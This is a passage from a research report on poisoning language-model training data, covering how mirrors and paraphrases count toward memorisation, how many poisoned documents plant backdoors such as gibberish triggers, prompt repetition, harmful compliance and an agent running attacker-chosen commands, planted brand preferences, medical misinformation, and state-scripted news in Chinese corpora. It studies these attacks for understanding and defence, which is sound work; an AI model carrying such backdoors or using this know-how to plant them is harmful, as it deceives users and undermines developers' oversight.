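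This makes it hard to apply the numbers to a full-scale model. Ten exposures spread evenly over the 5.93 trillion tokens of the Olmo mix would be about 590 billion tokens apart, which is longer than the entire Hubble training run. If only a text's share of the corpus mattered, 64 copies in the larger Hubble corpus would correspond to about 760 in the Olmo mix. But the larger Hubble models needed fewer copies than the smaller ones, and Llama 3.1 405B is about 50 times larger still. It reproduced an RT article of which DFRLab had found at least 17 captures, so either the model's size offsets much of the dilution or the real number of copies was much higher.

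Clean text may not dilute every kind of poison. For backdoors, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data.

### How much an altered copy counts

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, extended their earlier experiments to measure directly how much effect an altered copy has compared with an exact one. They again used 100-token passages, this time with four existing models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. In some runs they inserted increasing numbers of exact copies to produce a reference curve. In the others they inserted the original along with altered copies, then used the curve to find how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

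If the original plus nine altered copies scores as well as the original plus six exact copies, each altered copy counts as 6/9, or 0.67, of an exact copy. For recall, this ratio is the *s* in the dose formula. Ranges in the table cover the different models, and single figures are for GPT-Neo.

| Change to the 100-token passage | *s* for recall |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
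| Ten random tokens inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| Pieces reordered, so that 10% of token pairs swap order | 0.53 |
| 20-token pieces scattered separately through the data | 0.48 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Shared wording explains most of the variation in *s*. Replacing ten tokens with plausible alternatives instead of random ones raised *s* only from 0.54 to 0.65. Replacing 15 tokens at random, which badly damaged the meaning, still left *s* at 0.43, higher than for any of the paraphrases. Paraphrases that kept more of the original wording had a higher *s*. Those by GPT-4o retained 29 four-token runs on average, compared with 8 for Llama 3, so GPT-4o's higher *s* may only mean that it changed less.

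For the routes described earlier, this suggests an *s* of 0.6 or a little more for a reprint with a tenth of its words changed. (The 60–80% in the Imperial College summary covers insertions and other edits as well as replacements.) A full rewrite like those DC Weekly published would have an *s* of 0.1 to 0.35. The study did not include translations, but they share so few tokens with the original that their *s* for recall is presumably close to zero, apart from names and numbers.

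Near-copies can still outweigh exact copies when there are enough of them. Shilov and colleagues took 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus whose developers had already removed near-duplicate documents. On average, each passage also had about 4,000 near-copies within an edit distance of 14. At an *s* of 0.6, the bottom of the range the researchers give for that distance, these are worth 2,400 exact copies. The sample is a poor guide to ordinary articles, because hardly any text occurs 1,000 times and some of the near-copies came from templates, such as Wikipedia's entries on French communes.

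*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that models can sometimes complete a text word for word even though that exact text never appeared in training. So removing every verbatim copy of a passage is not enough to keep a model from reciting it.

### Knowledge in other words

A model that can finish an article's sentences may still be unable to answer questions about the article. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed this with invented biographies of 100,000 people. Each had six sentences about details such as birthplace, university and employer. The researchers trained a model on all the biographies, taught it to answer questions about some of the people, and then asked it about the others.

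Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on one biography per person, in fixed wording, and it answered questions about those people correctly only 9.7% of the time. With five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences in shuffled order, accuracy was over 96.6%. The first model had stored the facts, since it could recite the biographies, but it could retrieve them only when continuing a familiar text. The models were small by current standards, but *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses the same kind of biographies, cites evidence that small models store and use knowledge much as large ones do.

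Models trained on real web data can learn more usable knowledge from verbatim mirrors than the 9.7% alone would suggest. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed question-and-answer pairs about some of the people into pretraining, accuracy on the others passed 85% even with a single wording. Web corpora contain plenty of questions and answers, and developers now generate more.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) isolates this effect. The experiments used facts that the model had met only as plain statements, and tested whether it could produce them in another form, such as an entry in a list. What changed was how the training data presented *other* facts:

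| Other facts in the training data | Correct, list form | Correct, statement ending in a colon |
|---|---|---|
| All as plain statements | 0% | 2.4% |
| 5% in the forms of requests | 38.1% | 71.8% |
| 20% in the forms of requests | 74.4% | 88.0% |
| 5% as reworded statements | 0.3% | 6.2% |

Rewording statements as other statements barely helped. A modest number of unrelated facts in question-and-answer form made the tested facts retrievable, even though the tested facts had not been rewritten. All the harmless question-and-answer pages in a corpus could make a planted claim retrievable in the same way.

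Variety still matters for anything beyond simple retrieval. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared two ways of teaching facts to models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. One repeated the same sentence, and the other used restatements, questions and answers, and implications of the fact. The models then had to apply a fact, combine it with others or reason from a changed version of it. After repetition, lenient marking gave scores 26–28 percentage points higher than strict marking, because many answers were only approximately right. After varied training, the gap was 3–4 points.

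Wei and colleagues made the most direct comparison of mirrors with rewrites. They trained extra models on data in which every copy of a biography was a different paraphrase. They kept the number of copies the same and used software to check that each paraphrase preserved all the facts. Given the rest of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the missing detail 100% of the time after training on verbatim copies and 89% after training on paraphrases. Given only the person's name, it did better after paraphrases, at least when there were many of them. The 1-billion-parameter model, however, could not generate the details at all after training on paraphrases. When the researchers paraphrased exam questions in the same way, both models answered the original questions no better than chance.

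Researchers have not settled how much paraphrasing helps. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) notes that Allen-Zhu and Li's view conflicts with that of Chang and colleagues. One difference is that Allen-Zhu and Li taught the model to answer questions and then counted its correct answers, while Chang and colleagues tracked probabilities during pretraining. Those probabilities can rise well before a model gives the right answer.

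The best evidence on translations is indirect. Kazdan and colleagues took 1,000 web texts and their translations into Chinese, French and German, and calculated the gradient for each, which is the direction in which training on that text would change a model's internal numbers. In weaker models, the gradients of a text and its translation were often no more similar than those of two unrelated English texts. In stronger models, they were consistently more similar. A Russian article and its English version may therefore reinforce the same claim in a stronger model but hardly do so in a weaker one, although the researchers did not test what the models would output.

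### False facts from synthetic documents

Researchers have also taught models false claims on purpose, by having another model write many documents that take the claim for granted. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes 25 models, each trained on 10,000 such documents about a single false fact. The documents included news articles, textbook passages, scripts and commentary. When a user argued against the claims over several turns, they held up better than claims supplied in the prompt, even when the prompted models had been specially trained to adopt facts from prompts. Training used each document only once, so a model can learn a persistent false claim without any document being repeated.

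*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each to finetune each model, or about 20 million tokens on one subject. In one set, Kansas voters approved an abortion ban that they had actually rejected. Another set was about Roman concrete.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports experiments on which features of the documents matter. The researchers had Claude revise the documents to change one feature at a time, then trained models on each set. Making the documents consistent with one another and having them state the false claim more directly both strengthened the effect substantially. The documents' realism and the standing of the people and institutions making the claim mattered much less. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests.

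If this holds for pretraining, a reprint under a respected newspaper's name has little more effect per exposure than a copy on an obscure mirror, though it is more likely to pass the filters. Mirrors have the advantage of consistency, because their copies all agree. Rewrites that drop the claim, hedge it or change its details should be somewhat less effective.

These experiments show little about how many versions of a false claim the open web would need to contain for a model to learn it. Ten thousand documents were enough, but that isn't a minimum, and it is far more than the distribution routes described earlier usually supply. The model also saw the documents after pretraining, with little or no other training to follow. In a web corpus, the same documents would be scattered among trillions of tokens of other text, some of which would contradict them.

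### Harm from heavy repetition

Repetition can make a model worse in general, so developers have a reason to remove copies whether or not anyone has poisoned them. Kazdan and colleagues summarise the standard early reference, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), as showing that repeating a small part of the training data can make a model perform like a considerably smaller one. Wei and colleagues report significant damage when more than 3% of the data is repeated. *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews the later work and reports the same pattern, in which repetition reliably increases memorisation but too much of it can lower performance.

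Kazdan and colleagues tested how the damage changes with scale. They drew training documents at random, with repeats, from pools of between 100,000 and 100 million distinct documents, and trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. The smallest models did about as well as expected even with small pools, but the damage grew quickly with the size of the training run. A developer who tested a repetitive corpus only on small models would therefore underestimate the harm.

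Their theory gives a formula for how many independent documents a repetitive collection is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here *n* is the number of documents used in training, *K* is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ measures how similar the gradients are for two documents with the same meaning. ρ is 1 for exact copies and near 0 for versions that the model treats as unrelated. A million exact copies drawn from a pool of 100,000 documents are worth about 91,000 independent documents. A million paraphrases of the same pool, with a ρ of 0.3, would be worth about 250,000. Training models large enough to test this with real paraphrases was too expensive, so the training runs used exact repeats as a worst case.

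Redundant text wastes training data, but the redundancy does not weaken a planted claim. If two versions of the claim change the model in the same direction, the model learns little new from the second, but training on it still pushes the model further towards the claim.

The damage from repetition also puts no practical limit on how many times a single article can be copied. Three per cent of the Olmo mix is about 178 billion tokens, or 178 million copies of a 1,000-token article. Wei and colleagues inserted some texts 256 times and found no loss of general ability, since all the insertions together made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

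### Mirrors or rewrites

Each machine-written paraphrase that reaches training increases a model's recall between an eighth and a third as much as a verbatim mirror does. Mirrors have an even larger advantage for backdoors, because paraphrasing usually destroys the trigger.

For a claim that a model can state in its own words, rewrites that keep the claim probably affect a large model at least as much as mirrors do. The evidence does not support a precise figure for *s*, but 1 is a reasonable working value, and the true value may be higher. Much of the benefit of variety may come from the first few wordings, since five were enough in the biography experiments. Once an article exists in several forms, further mirrors may add nearly as much as further rewrites.

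Duplicate removal changes the comparison. Suppose an article has nine other versions, and all ten pages pass every other stage. These are the effective doses if text matching catches every mirror and no rewrite:

| Nine other versions | Effect | Dose without duplicate removal | Dose with text matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim mirrors | Recall or usable claim | 10 | 1 |
| Paraphrases, all keeping the claim | Recall | 2.2–4.1 | 2.2–4.1 |
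| Paraphrases, all keeping the claim | Usable claim | About 10 | About 10 |
| Paraphrases, 65% keeping the claim | Usable claim | About 6.9 | About 6.9 |

In tests by Graf and colleagues, 65% of manipulated claims survived paraphrasing. When text matching is used to remove duplicates, rewrites contribute more in total than mirrors even to recall, although each rewrite contributes much less than a mirror. The gap is smaller in practice because pipelines such as FineWeb's keep mirrors captured in different snapshots.

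## How many poisoned documents change a model

The effective dose adds up all the versions of a text, but it means little unless we know how much poisoned text it takes to change a model. Researchers measure this by mixing known amounts of poisoned text into training data and testing the models trained on it. They have disagreed about whether the amount required grows with the size of the corpus. A few hundred reprints might be enough if the requirement is a fixed number of documents, but if it is a fixed share of the training data, they would be too few to matter in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

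### Doses measured as a share

In a paper from October 2024, Zhang and colleagues assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. Some models received the belief manipulation described earlier. Others received a backdoor whose trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt (which may be confidential) or comply with a harmful request. They then gave every model two common kinds of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and preference training, which teaches it to favour the better of two answers.

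Three of the four attacks survived. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts. Models with planted beliefs favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, including on questions that weren't in the training data. The backdoor for harmful requests did not measurably survive. Its trigger often made the models incoherent, but there was no consistent rise in unsafe answers as measured by a safety classifier.

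The researchers tested smaller shares of poisoned data only for the gibberish backdoor. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. The effect was still clear at 0.001%, or a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%. *Train Once, Answer All* later repeated two of the attacks in one training run, reusing the shares of 0.1% for the prompt-repeating backdoor and 0.01% for gibberish.

But this design cannot show whether the share of poisoned text matters or the absolute amount. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% was always 100 million tokens. To separate the two, researchers have to keep the amount of poisoned text fixed and change the amount of clean data.

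*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports an earlier experiment of this kind on models that learn to match images with captions. A backdoor planted with 300 poisoned examples worked equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million samples. With only 75 examples, the backdoor held up in datasets of up to a million samples but weakened at two and three million.

### 250 documents at every size

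Souly and colleagues ran the equivalent test on language models in October 2025, using the gibberish backdoor. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

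The researchers measured success using perplexity, which is roughly one divided by the probability a model gives to a typical token, so gibberish scores very high. They compared the text each model generated from 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 in average perplexity meant the text had noticeably broken down.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 or 500 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.007% of the smallest corpus and 0.00016% of the largest, but this 43-fold difference in share had little effect on the outcome. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, most consistently in the runs with 500.

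Measured in tokens, this result agrees well with the earlier study. The 100 documents that failed to create the backdoor contained about 168,000 tokens, and the 250 that succeeded contained 420,000. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect with 100,000 tokens and a clear one with a million. Both results are compatible with a minimum between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens for this backdoor, although the studies measured success at different stages of training.

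Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution from their extra clean data. This can't be the whole explanation, because quadrupling the clean data without changing the model's size also made little difference. However, they tested no more than 40 tokens per parameter. A 13-billion-parameter model trained once on the full Olmo mix would get about 456, or 23 times as many as the model of that size they trained. Nobody has shown that 250 poisoned documents would still be enough at that ratio.

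They found nearly the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a finished Meta assistant, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. The fitted curve for the success rate S was:

S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here *n* is the dataset size and β is the number of poisoned samples. For an 80% success rate, the formula requires about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000, an increase of about 11% for a hundred times as much data. The researchers caution that many other formulas would fit the same results. For pretraining, their fitted curve did not depend on the amount of data.

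### Poison in bunches

A model trains on text in batches and updates its parameters after each one. Souly and colleagues tested whether it matters how the poison is spread across batches. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through its original training. The poison taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Depending on the run, they poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, and poisoned samples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch.

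The total number of poisoned samples again mattered most, and the frequency of poisoned batches made no difference. But when each poisoned batch contained more poisoned samples, the model needed a larger total to learn the backdoor. The researchers think that learning it takes a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and packing the same samples into fewer batches provides fewer of those updates.

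This is unlikely to matter for poisoned text from the web because developers shuffle their data. Pythia's full training run has 143,000 batches. If 250 poisoned documents fall into them at random, the chance that no two share a batch is about 80%.

The researchers also tested whether timing matters by starting the poisoning a quarter of the way through Pythia's training, halfway through and almost at the end. At each point, four batches made up entirely of poison were enough to plant the backdoor, however much clean text the model had already trained on. At 1,024 samples per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned samples, many more than the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor. The higher number fits the finding about dense batches, though the two backdoors also differ in difficulty.

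### What clean training removes

Those tests measured success soon after training on the poison, so they did not measure forgetting. When the researchers trained Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 more batches, the backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but three conditions were too few to show a pattern. In a separate test, they trained on five fully poisoned batches near the end of the run and then on clean text for the rest. Success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so most of the loss came early. In the main experiments, by contrast, poisoned documents kept appearing until the end of training.

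Post-training can be much more effective at weakening a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor almost disappeared. They also planted the same backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through fine-tuning. Training that model on 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% but did not remove it.

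Those examples trained the models to do the opposite of what the backdoor did. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor will do this only by luck, or because the planted behaviour is one developers already train against. This may explain why, in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, safety training overwrote the backdoor for harmful requests but not the one for gibberish. Assistants get a lot of training in refusing harmful requests and hardly any in responding sensibly after a strange string.

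So far, the figure of 250 documents has been shown only for raw models, because Souly and colleagues did not put the models with the gibberish backdoor through realistic post-training. The earlier study did this with its models, and the backdoor survived when the poisoned text amounted to a million tokens.

### Harder behaviour takes more poison

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026, tests a harder behavior than gibberish, which is probably one of the easiest things to teach a model. The backdoor makes an agent, a model that can run commands on a computer, run a command the attacker chose. The researchers trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, all on the same 100 billion tokens, followed by fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on clean data.

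When 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned, the more effective of two triggers made the largest model run the command 50.9% of the time on a single try, and at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. For the less effective trigger, these figures were 1.8% and 10.5%. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each try, about 44% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 tries, rather than 10.5%, so the successes came from a small group of prompts. Clean models never ran the command, and poisoned models ran it in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent.

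A share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents of around 200 tokens each. The next table shows results for the less effective trigger at this share and lower ones. Each row is a single training run, and success means at least one hit in 32 tries after all post-training.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
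| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0% |

The 1.4% result means even 2,500 documents can still have a small effect after full post-training. But 50,000 documents had a slightly smaller effect in the same model, which the researchers attribute to chance. Results vary widely between runs. At the full dose, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, and the table uses the highest. Across different models, the same 50,000 documents gave results from 0.6% to 20.8%. These results are too noisy to show whether the number of poisoned documents or their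 share of the training data matters for this backdoor.

These experiments show that 250 poisoned documents are not always enough to create a backdoor. The backdoor never worked in the five runs that used 250, including one with the more effective trigger in the largest model. Document length explains only part of this failure. The 250 documents contained only about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 for the gibberish backdoor. But the run with 2,500 documents had slightly more tokens than the gibberish experiments, and its backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts.

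### Shifting a preference

A planted article is more likely to carry a claim than a backdoor. Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over a competitor in three pairs: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote short questions and answers promoting the favoured company and used 40 of them as poison. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter. The researchers then used Zhang and colleagues' probability test to check which company the model favoured in 20 new comparisons for each pair.

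Clean models favoured the chosen company 51–57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, before and after fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples.

| Parameters | Before, 0.001% poison | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After, 0.001% poison | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
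| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, a share of 0.001% had nearly four times the effect on the largest model as on the smallest. But the larger models also had larger corpora, so the same share meant more poison. If a model has N parameters and the poison share is *r*, the poison amounts to 40 × N × r tokens. Dividing by about 50 tokens per text and by 40 texts gives the number of times each text appeared:

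R = N × r / 50

At a share of 0.001%, each text appeared about 13 times in the smallest model's training and 260 times in the largest's. At 0.1%, the numbers were 1,300 and 26,000. This makes it possible to compare models that trained on each text about equally often, even though the poison made up very different shares of their data:

| Appearances of each text | Smaller model | Larger model, a tenth of the share |
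|---|---|---|
| About 130–140 | 65 million parameters, 0.01%: +9.5 | 709 million parameters, 0.001%: +11.1 |
| 260–300 | 150 million, 0.01%: +16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001%: +11.2 |
| 1,300–1,400 | 65 million, 0.1%: +18.6 | 709 million, 0.01%: +17.6 |
| 2,600–3,000 | 150 million, 0.1%: +20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01%: +18.7 |

When the share was cut to a tenth, the effect shrank by 1 or 2 points in two of the four comparisons and by nearly 5 in another, and it grew slightly in the fourth. When the smallest model received a tenth of the share, and so a tenth of the exposures, the effect shrank by 9 points. Before post-training, belief manipulation therefore also seems to depend more on the number of exposures than on their share of the corpus. But Graf and colleagues didn't design the experiment to test this, and model size changes along with the corpus, so larger models may be making up for dilution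 by learning more from each exposure.

The effect levelled off after each text had appeared about 1,300 times, so another mirror of the same text would then add almost nothing. No model favoured the chosen company more than 74% of the time on average.

This experiment is an easy case for belief manipulation. Few web pages compare Boeing with Airbus on after-sales service, so little other text competed with the planted claims. On a disputed subject such as a war, a larger corpus contains more text that contradicts the poison, and the poison's share of the text on that subject might matter more than the number of poisoned documents. Zhang and colleagues planted claims that ordinary text contradicts, such as that Mont Blanc is higher than Everest, and these claims also shifted the models' answers. But they tried only one dose, 0.1%, which would be about 6 billion tokens in the Olmo mix.

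### Medical misinformation

The best-known result on harmful false claims comes from a study by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes how they put false medical information into a popular training dataset. The false text made up 0.001% of the data. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, this increased harmful completions by 4.8% on prompts meant to provoke them. Scores on standard language tests did not change, so those tests would not have revealed the poisoning. NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, describes the increase in the risk of medical harm as significant.

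This share is also the lowest dose in the company experiment and the lowest at which the gibberish backdoor clearly survived post-training. The match is partly a result of researchers choosing doses in steps of ten, so it may not reflect a common threshold. The share also can't be carried over to a bigger corpus. In the Olmo mix, 0.001% is about 59 million tokens, or 59,000 copies of a 1,000-token article. If the effect depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share, far fewer copies would be enough.

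Alber and colleagues also developed a defence that checks a model's answers against a database of medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Such a check works regardless of how the false claim got into the model or how many copies carried it, but it needs a reliable database, which political subjects usually lack.

### Damage to the model as a whole

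Poison can also make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of the training tokens were corrupted. They then measured how much worse the poisoned one predicted clean text. The damage approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the share of poison, and C and *a* are fitted numbers. The researchers prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with the share of poison, *a* should normally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. In their experiments, *a* was not a whole number and varied with model size and training length. They suspect the cause is rare examples, which account for much of what a model learns.

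The training runs in each comparison used the same number of tokens, so this law also can't show whether the effect depends on the share of poisoned documents or their number. It mainly shows that "poisoning" covers different effects. The researchers used larger shares than the backdoor studies because they were studying general damage to the model. A few hundred copies of an article could plausibly plant a claim but would do no measurable general damage.

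### Why the results disagree on model size

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are safer or more vulnerable after post-training. Post-training reduced the company preference more in larger models. At the 0.1% dose, the 65-million-parameter model kept 40% of the effect and the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 14%. But the agent backdoor's success rate after post-training rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%.

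Some of the contrast comes from how the studies measured the backdoors. Graf and colleagues tested each raw model in the same format as its poison, but tested the fine-tuned models in a new chat format. Some of the loss could come from this change, and larger models may be better at treating the two formats as different situations. In the agent study, the raw models had not yet learned the format of the test, so the backdoor hardly showed until fine-tuning taught them to act as agents. With the most effective trigger, the rate in the middle-sized model rose from 2.9% before post-training to 55.9% after fine-tuning. Post-training therefore revealed a behaviour that the model had already learned, although it weakened the behaviour in the company experiment.

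The content of post-training probably matters too. Clean examples never contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them may do little to change how the model responds to it. A company preference has no trigger, so any training that changes how the model answers ordinary questions can affect it.

The poison was also more varied in the agent study, which used about 500,000 different documents, whereas the company experiment repeated 40 short texts up to 26,000 times each. Models that learn from a single wording often can't use what they learned in another form, as Allen-Zhu and Li found with biographies. If larger models memorised the 40 texts more thoroughly, more of the effect may have depended on the exact wording. This would also fit the result for texts without dialogue labels, which are the closest to ordinary prose. In the largest model, these texts added 18.2 points before fine-tuning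 and subtracted 0.3 after it.

Counting at least one hit in 32 tries as a success makes the agent backdoor look stronger, but it doesn't explain the trend, because the single-try rate also rose, from 0.7% to 10.9% to 50.9%.

None of these explanations is certain, because no experiment has varied the factors one at a time. The results on planted beliefs also conflict. Zhang and colleagues still found a consistent bias after post-training, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Apart from the agent backdoor, the only attack in their study that clearly grew stronger with model size was the one that made models repeat their prompts. It would be unwise to extend either trend to today's largest models, which are many times bigger than any tested.

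### From 250 documents to 250 copies

The 250 poisoned documents were all different, so the evidence doesn't show that 250 reprints of one poisoned article would be enough to change a model. The documents had only the trigger and the general pattern of breaking down after it in common, and that pattern was the only thing the model could learn from all of them.

With 250 copies of a single document, the same words would always come before the trigger and the same gibberish after it. A model could then memorise the gibberish. This is realistic at that number of copies, since Wei and colleagues found that a model could perfectly separate texts inserted 256 times from unseen ones. Such a model might recite the gibberish after the original text but do nothing unusual when the trigger appeared elsewhere.

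The company experiment offers stronger evidence that copies can work, because it repeated the same 40 texts many times and the preference still appeared in new comparisons. The belief experiment by Zhang and colleagues must also have repeated its texts, since it had only 4,000 short dialogues (40 questions for each of 100 comparisons) to fill 100 million tokens. If all the comparisons shared those tokens and a dialogue took about 50, each dialogue appeared around 500 times, in several chat formats.

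But the company experiment repeated 40 different texts, not one. They gave different reasons for the preference, such as safety, cost and comfort, and every dose included this variety. Nobody compared using these 40 texts 260 times each with using a single text 10,400 times or 10,400 different texts once. Both designs also used short questions and answers much like those in the test, rather than text resembling an ordinary news article. Waight and colleagues used more realistic material when they trained a model further on Chinese scripted news.

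None of these studies compares one poisoned document repeated *n* times with *n* different poisoned documents, and no other known experiment does. The closest is Wei and colleagues' comparison of verbatim and paraphrased biographies, which tested harmless facts. It suggests that exact copies of a planted claim have some effect on a model and that differently worded versions can have a larger one. Applying that result to backdoors would be a guess.

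Counting poisoned text by the document is a problem even without copying, because documents vary in length. Graf and colleagues use the figure of 250 documents to estimate how many pages an attacker would need to reach with comments, but a 50-token comment is about one thirty-fourth as long as the average document in the gibberish experiments. The smallest dose in the company experiment was about 520 appearances of such short texts, and it shifted the preference by only 3 points.

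Duplicate removal increases the difference in effect between many poisoned documents and many copies of one page. The 250 gibberish documents share almost no wording, so text matching would leave them all in the corpus. If the 250 were identical copies, comparing pages across the whole corpus would leave only one. FineWeb's rule, which keeps one copy per snapshot, would leave at most 96. That is just below the 100 different documents that failed to plant the simplest backdoor, although the model would see the page more often if the developer repeated it during training.

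## Evidence from propaganda networks and scripted news

In the poisoning experiments, researchers prepared the text and controlled the amount. Real propaganda is harder to measure but closer to the syndicated articles this report is about. The best measurement so far of such articles in a training corpus is of news scripted by the Chinese state, and there is some evidence that these articles change a model's answers. Russia's Pravda network has had more publicity, but researchers disagree about how much it affects chatbots and whether any effect comes from training or web search.

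### Scripted news in a Chinese corpus

The Chinese government writes some news articles centrally and directs newspapers to print them. An earlier study had identified 530,694 of these articles among about 10 million published from 2012 to 2022. Waight and colleagues added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas and carries approved news. They then searched the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, for wording from both sets.

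A document counted as a match if its cosine similarity with a state article was at least 0.2. Here, cosine similarity compares counts of five-word sequences, using the same formula as for embeddings. Two 500-word texts, each with 496 different sequences, reach 0.2 if they share 100 of them, so a single common passage of 104 words is enough. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs to test the threshold. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 86% involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

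More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3.28% to 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Pages about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate. If a planted claim competes with other text on the same subject, these higher rates matter more than the 1.64%.

Most of the matches were on sites with no obvious link to the state. Known government or news domains accounted for 12.2% of the matches, compared with 7.64% of all the Chinese documents. The true share is probably higher, since the list of 3,383 news sites was incomplete. Still, the ten domains with the most matches together had only about 21,400, less than 1% of the total. They included the state news agency Xinhua, a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction.

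Waight and colleagues suggest two explanations. Common Crawl stores pages from outlets that have to print the scripts, and official phrasing also spreads across the Chinese web without anyone ordering each page to use it. They think the second is probably more common.

### Five matches per article

The 3.1 million matches average about 4.3 matching documents for each of the 729,566 source articles. After the researchers removed duplicates from the two collections, 621,827 articles remained, which raises the ratio to 5.0.

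Neither number is an amplification factor. Calculating one requires knowing how many exposures the original pages would have had alone, and the study does not measure how many of the source articles are in CulturaX. The ratio also has errors in both directions. It overstates the number of copies because most matching documents share only some passages with a state article, and many combine several unrelated texts. Some of the shared phrases may also predate the article they matched.

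On the other hand, CulturaX's developers had already removed duplicates, so the count missed many full reprints. The source collection probably also contains several newspapers' versions of the same script, which would mean there were fewer than 621,827 distinct texts to copy.

A comparison with Wikipedia avoids some of these problems. Waight and colleagues ran the same test with 745,640 Chinese Wikipedia articles, which matched about 246,000 documents, or 0.13% of the corpus. That is 0.33 matching documents per Wikipedia article, and state articles have about 15 times as many. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because official news is more formulaic than an encyclopedia and because China blocks Wikipedia, which makes it harder for mainland sites to copy its articles.

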